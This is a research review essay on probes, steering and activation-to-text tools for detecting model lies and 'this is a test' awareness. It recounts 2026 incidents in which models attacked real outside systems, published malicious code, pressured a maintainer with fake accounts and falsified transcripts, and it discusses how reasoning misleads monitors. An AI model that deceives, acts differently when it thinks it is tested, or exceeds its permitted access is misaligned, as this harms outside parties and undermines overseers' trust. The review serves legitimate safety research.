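Google DeepMind's team proposes this sort of arrangement. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so they can screen every output. AI investigators could then examine the flagged cases, for example by changing details of the situation to see what caused the behaviour. In the example above, they would examine about 1% of all outputs. They would never see the cases the probe misses, so it makes sense to set the probe's threshold low and accept more false alarms at the first stage.

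### Topic, tone and obedience

Mistakes of this kind matter less if better training data can remove them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) investigated which features probes rely on. They had three models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They counted a character's claim as a lie if the same model consistently gave the correct answer when answering as an ordinary assistant.

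The researchers tested eight earlier probes, most of which could separate the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones. But the two kinds of answer followed different system prompts, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the character. The researchers therefore put both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test of obedience, the model had to solve a simple sum and put the result in square brackets. The correct answer broke the formatting rule and the wrong one followed it, as with "(13)" and "[11]" for 7 + 6.

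| What the probe learned from | AUROC, separate prompts | AUROC, same character prompt | AUROC, obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kinds of fact, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

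Several probes performed far worse when both answers had the same prompt, and all the earlier probes in the table failed the obedience test. In their training data, honest answers were usually also obedient, and the probes had learned to rely on that correlation.

The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Some of its training examples order the model to answer wrongly, so that the obedient answer is false. That training meant the probe was bound to do well on the obedience test. Its success with the characters is more informative because its training examples included none. The researchers expect that other misleading features remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for such features almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 with the characters.

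This result answers part of the objection. With the right training data, a linear probe can recover what a model would normally say is true, even while the model says the opposite in character. But a probe that does better on this test will also more reliably flag false lines written for a villain in a novel or spoken by an actor. The probe detects known falsehoods, so a deception monitor would also need a way to tell whether anyone is being misled.

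### Which examples are really deception?

Smith and colleagues raise a more basic problem. They argue, for three reasons, that there are hardly any examples researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and a fair test of a deception detector needs such examples.

Apparent deception may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned to respond to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A model may also be playing along with a story. In one test prompt, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and after a breach the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze, as if writing fiction.

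A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. Labeling that claim a lie based on what Gemini says in other conversations may therefore be wrong.

Wrong labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is. In an early version of the hazardous multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 often gave a wrong answer and then openly stated that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A detector of deceptive intent would be right not to flag these responses, but the test would count them as misses.

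Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation to see what a behaviour depends on. In the maze, a researcher could tell the agent that its partner has already seen the reward. An agent that says "down" to mislead its partner would then have little reason to say it, while an agent that says it by reflex would say it anyway. This test requires many runs for each example, and it works only if the agent believes what the researcher tells it.

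They also consider the less ambitious goal of detecting statements the model knows to be false, which are easier to produce and label. A monitor for such statements would still be useful, but it would miss the agent that reports only its last cue. Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs also make it hard to establish what a model knows to be false.

### Planting the belief first

Another reply is to fine-tune a belief into the model, so that researchers know what it believes before it lies. Smith and colleagues doubt that this avoids the problem, because researchers still have to check that the model has adopted the belief. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

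They then trained 13 models of their own, based on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One type believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on math questions in English. To make such a model, they wrote a system prompt that described the hidden behaviour and collected responses to about 2,000 questions. They removed any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, then fine-tuned the model on the rest without the prompt.

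Models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender also acted on it in some new tasks. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, a model trained to believe the user was a woman used the feminine forms a woman would use about herself. On such tasks, one version of Qwen acted on the belief in 60% of cases and the other in 78%. Even a model that fully held the belief might not reach 100%, because many of the tasks could be answered without it.

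The researchers compared the Goldowsky-Dill probe with one trained on activations from the model's reply to "Did you lie?". The two probes had balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81 on lies that the same base models told because of a prompt, but only 0.52 and 0.65 on the models with planted beliefs, where guessing would score 0.5.

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the planted beliefs, so they ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but the threshold set on ordinary chat didn't suit these cases. The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When a prompt, instead of fine-tuning, made a model hide the user's gender, the Goldowsky-Dill probe was still at chance while the other scored 0.85. The Goldowsky-Dill probe evidently can't detect this kind of lie, while fine-tuning seems to weaken the other probe.

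A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only responses in which the belief was visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test is circular, since proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Such tests can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect.

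They conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with 95% confidence, but might still contribute to an audit that also uses other evidence. In a comparison of 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, all the detectors they tried tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. It isn't known whether the same holds for lies that a model learns in training.

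None of the models in that study had learned to evade the detectors, but *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can be trained so that such a readout fails. Cooney and colleagues add that a model that recognizes a test of lie detectors might tell lies that are easier to detect there than in normal use.

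## Can a model's internals show whether it thinks it is being tested?

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in it than in normal use, which would make the test misleading. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Whether a conversation is a test is a hidden variable, because the model usually has to infer it from clues.

Suppose 1% of a model's conversations are tests, and the model notices a clue that is 20 times as common in tests as in real use, such as a company with an oddly generic name. By Bayes' rule, its belief that this is a test should rise from 1% to 17%. If half of its conversations were tests, the same clue should raise the belief to 95%. Nobody knows how often a model should expect a test, so researchers have no exact belief to compare with its activations and usually label each prompt by where it came from instead.

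### Probes for "this is a test"

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes from pairs of examples. In one pair, the user asks whether the model is aware that it is in an evaluation, and the model answers yes in one example and no in the other. The probe direction is the difference between the average activations for testing and for deployment (real use), scaled to a standard length:

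w = (ā_test − ā_deploy) / ‖ā_test − ā_deploy‖

The score for a new activation a is a·w. Six training datasets and 80 layers gave 480 probes. For each dataset, the researchers kept the probe with the highest AUROC on separate prompts labeled as testing or deployment, then validated those six further. They also compared the probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens.

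The separate prompts matter because a probe trained on pairs like this one could learn to detect "yes" instead of awareness of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used the same training data and labeled prompts on models of different sizes, and found that the probes' performance rose predictably with size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test and deployment prompts were linearly separable at some layers of all six open-weight models it examined. The models put only part of this awareness into words. In the Olmo 3 family, which has public checkpoints from different stages of training, the separation became sharper after pretraining.

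### Test prompts look different

A benchmark question often has numbered options and formal wording, while a real user might type half a sentence. A probe could therefore separate tests from chat by format alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two independently:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from standard benchmarks | Real chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
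| Casual format | Opening turns from a dialogue benchmark | Real chat requests |

Most earlier probes were trained on only the top left and bottom right cells. A probe that detected only format would score an AUROC of 1 on those two cells and 0 on the other two, where it would rank every pair the wrong way round. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Devbunova found that the standard probes mostly tracked format, but that training on pairs in which format and context varied separately recovered a real signal about context. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models depend less on format.

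The new cells have weaknesses too. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the chat requests, so a probe might detect its style. The opening line of a benchmark dialogue may also contain no sign that it comes from a benchmark, so a model that takes it for ordinary chat is wrong according to the label even though it has made no mistake.

Labels from the model's own behaviour avoid that problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would emit a special marker in its response. The best of ten probes read the activations just before the model began to reason. Its median AUROC across four benchmarks was 0.661, and its result was statistically compatible with chance on two of them. Directions built by contrasting examples, as in the 2025 studies, had medians of 0.45 to 0.56. One of these directions scored 0.931 on one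 benchmark, so testing on that benchmark alone would have overstated its overall performance.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model often said during alignment tests that it seemed to be in a test. This made its good behaviour in those tests hard to interpret. Researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that represented this awareness, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. Sonnet 4.5 then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved somewhat more often.

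*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses this work as its motivating example. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of strategy, Neel Nanda stresses that simple steering did better here than more complex methods. Steering is a good use of internals because researchers only need to weaken the model's belief enough to see whether the behaviour depends on it, and they can do that without reading the belief perfectly.

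The result suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on the model's belief that it was being tested, but steering can also change behaviour for other reasons. Many alignment tests present a moral dilemma, so a direction for "this is a test" may overlap with one for "this is an ethical problem". Suppressing the test direction could then make the model less attentive to ethics in general. A comparison with random vectors couldn't rule out this overlap.

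Later models made the problem more pressing. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found cases where the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

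In the best-documented case, the models correctly believed they were in a test but misjudged what they could reach from it. Anthropic gave several Claude models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In four incidents, models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to outsiders. The most worrying involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository.

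Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30. It described them as closer to operational failures and said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The models had regularly said so in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

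Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the network was real. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate instances of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. But during the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning for only three actions, about 1% of the total.

This comparison is a substitute for the exact belief, and it somewhat exaggerates the error because the separate instances had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. That prompt was a good reason to expect a simulation at first, but later evidence should have outweighed it. If a model is 99% sure it is in a simulation and then sees three independent signs that are each five times as likely on a real network as in a simulation, its belief in a real network should rise from 1% to 56%. Mythos 5 saw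 many more than three signs over nearly 1,900 actions.

Mythos 5's stated belief also became less accurate over time. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and later to almost zero, even though evidence that the network was real kept growing.

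Mythos 5's answers also depended on how Anthropic asked the question. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. When it acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. At least some of these answers can't have been honest reports of a stable belief.

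### Changing the evidence and watching the action

Researchers can test a model's stated reason for acting without looking inside the model. If a model attacks because it believes the target is simulated, evidence that the target is real should make it stop. Anthropic added such evidence to the transcripts, let the models continue from there, and counted how often they kept acting outside the exercise. It did the same with evidence about permission.

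| Model and change | Went on without the change | Went on with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, signs that the network was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5, a plain statement that the target was on the public internet | about 45% | 0% |
| Internal research model, reasoning that began by saying the target was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7, a record showing that the company was real | 69% | 67% |
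| Opus 4.7, a notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, a note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

When Mythos 5 saw signs of a real network, the share of replays in which it said the network might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions stayed the same. Its belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain what it did. The belief still mattered, since the plain statement stopped the model from using its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. Perhaps it was willing to continue unless it was almost certain that the target was real, which would be reckless even for a model that sincerely thought a simulation was more likely.

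The internal research model's decision depended much more on the content of its reasoning. When Anthropic made the reasoning begin with a statement that the target was simulated, the model never stopped, while with a neutral opening it stopped 14% of the time. Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually said correctly that it was dealing with a real company, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. A probe that perfectly detected whether Opus 4.7 thought its target was real could therefore have missed the mistaken belief behind its actions.

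The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing also mattered. A reminder to stay within the exercise made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since the model presumably still had access to the instruction.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran similar replays after an incident in its own tests. In July, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary that replaces a long transcript when the model's context fills up. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.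 They then let the model continue with simulated tools in some runs, and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task in others.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

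The model may have worked out whether the maintainer was real only when a question required it, which could explain the apparently large gap between belief and action. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many of the others, the model may never have considered whether the maintainer was real.

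When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was simulated, its reasoning was often poor. For instance, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file shouldn't change the odds. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have favored each side some of the time.

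Replays have their own weakness, because a model that calls its surroundings simulated is now correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognized the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it also wrote more often that it might be in a test of its alignment, and the researchers think this may partly explain its better behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the newer models' improvement comes from training and how much from awareness of being evaluated.

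Evaluation awareness can affect behaviour in opposite ways. A model that thinks nobody around it is real may attack, while one that thinks someone is checking its behaviour may hold back. A probe trained to separate tests from real use could give both models the same score. AISI recommends that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while it was on the real internet.

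Researchers can also give a model a belief through training and see how it acts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. Because the researchers chose the belief, they could learn about the model's goal from its actions, much as in the lamp maze. The method doesn't need a probe, but it depends on the model really adopting the belief.

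### Translating activations into text

These experiments show what a model's actions depend on, but a model may also hold a belief that it neither states nor acts on. To look for one in the incidents, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, or NLAs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they work. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

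1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the vector.

Reinforcement learning trains both parts to make the reproduced vector as close as possible to the original. Unlike a probe, an NLA needs no labels, so it can reveal something the researchers had not thought to look for.

This training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. Suppose an agent in the noisy T-maze has seen two "up" cues. The description "it has seen two up cues and expects the reward to be up" might produce an accurate reconstruction, but so might "it knows that the reward is up". The second description presents a belief of 0.94 as certainty, and the reconstruction score could easily fail to reflect the difference.

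Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation when the context implied it. The researchers supported their case studies by using other interpretability methods and varying the prompts. In a test where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with NLAs did better than agents without them. This is good evidence that NLAs help to generate leads, but weaker evidence that any particular sentence they produce is correct.

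Other tools give single words instead of descriptions. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text. The Jacobian lens reads out concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. In preliminary results from Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a version that discards noisy data recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. A single word leaves less room for invented detail than a paragraph does, but it is harder to interpret. If a lens returns the word "real", the model may think that something is real or may only be considering the question.

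### What the activations showed

Anthropic applied NLAs and the T-lens to the Mythos 5 incident. The model explicitly referred to a simulated environment in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. For example, the NLA described a real payment page while the model wrote about a simulated one. The T-lens detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often where the model called the environment simulated (11.6% of token positions) than in matched text (8.2%).

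Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. The NLA result may be weaker than it looks because the verbalizer began as a copy of Mythos 5, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 classified 79% of the tool outputs as real when shown them without the context. If an activation contained a good description of a payment page, the verbalizer itself might have inferred that the page was real. Running the same NLA on an exercise with a realistic but truly simulated network would help show how often this happens.

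Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was making excuses. It counted a signal only if at least three of five NLA samples showed it on at least ten tokens. Among 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated and its actions harmless, 103 (4%) met this standard. Some samples described the model as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for why it could continue, so the NLA may simply have described the text. Repeated sampling removes chance errors, but it can't rule out this explanation.

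For the internal research model, the NLAs showed a consistent signal of rationalization at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise, the activations gave no evidence that it secretly doubted the simulation in its original reasoning, and the tools' results mostly matched what it wrote. The case against Mythos 5's stated belief therefore rests mainly on the edited transcripts and contradictory answers, with a little support from the activations.

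Investigators can't always query the model they are investigating. In another July incident, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the 91-page report by METR, an independent evaluation group, never mentions activations or interpretability. METR could not query the main model involved, so it relied largely on about 1,300 transcripts. It found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

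### Monitors that look inside

A false belief in the written reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as the model. When Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that they had no real consequences. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model eventually wrote about the harm it had done, and it flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone.

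Activations are another source of information, and developers already use them in monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic that starts with activation probes. The levels above the probes are a model that reviews cases, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and human staff.

According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team is now focusing on ways to detect misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. The Mythos 5 incident shows the limits of doing this with tools that translate activations into text. A signal on 19% of the relevant actions might help in deciding which transcripts to examine, but it would be a poor basis for blocking a model or declaring it honest.

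The need for such tools is growing because written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models were also better at controlling what their reasoning showed when told to. If a model works out silently that it is being tested, a monitor will find no sign of this in its written reasoning. The model must still compute that conclusion in its activations if its behaviour is to depend on it, but AISI concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.
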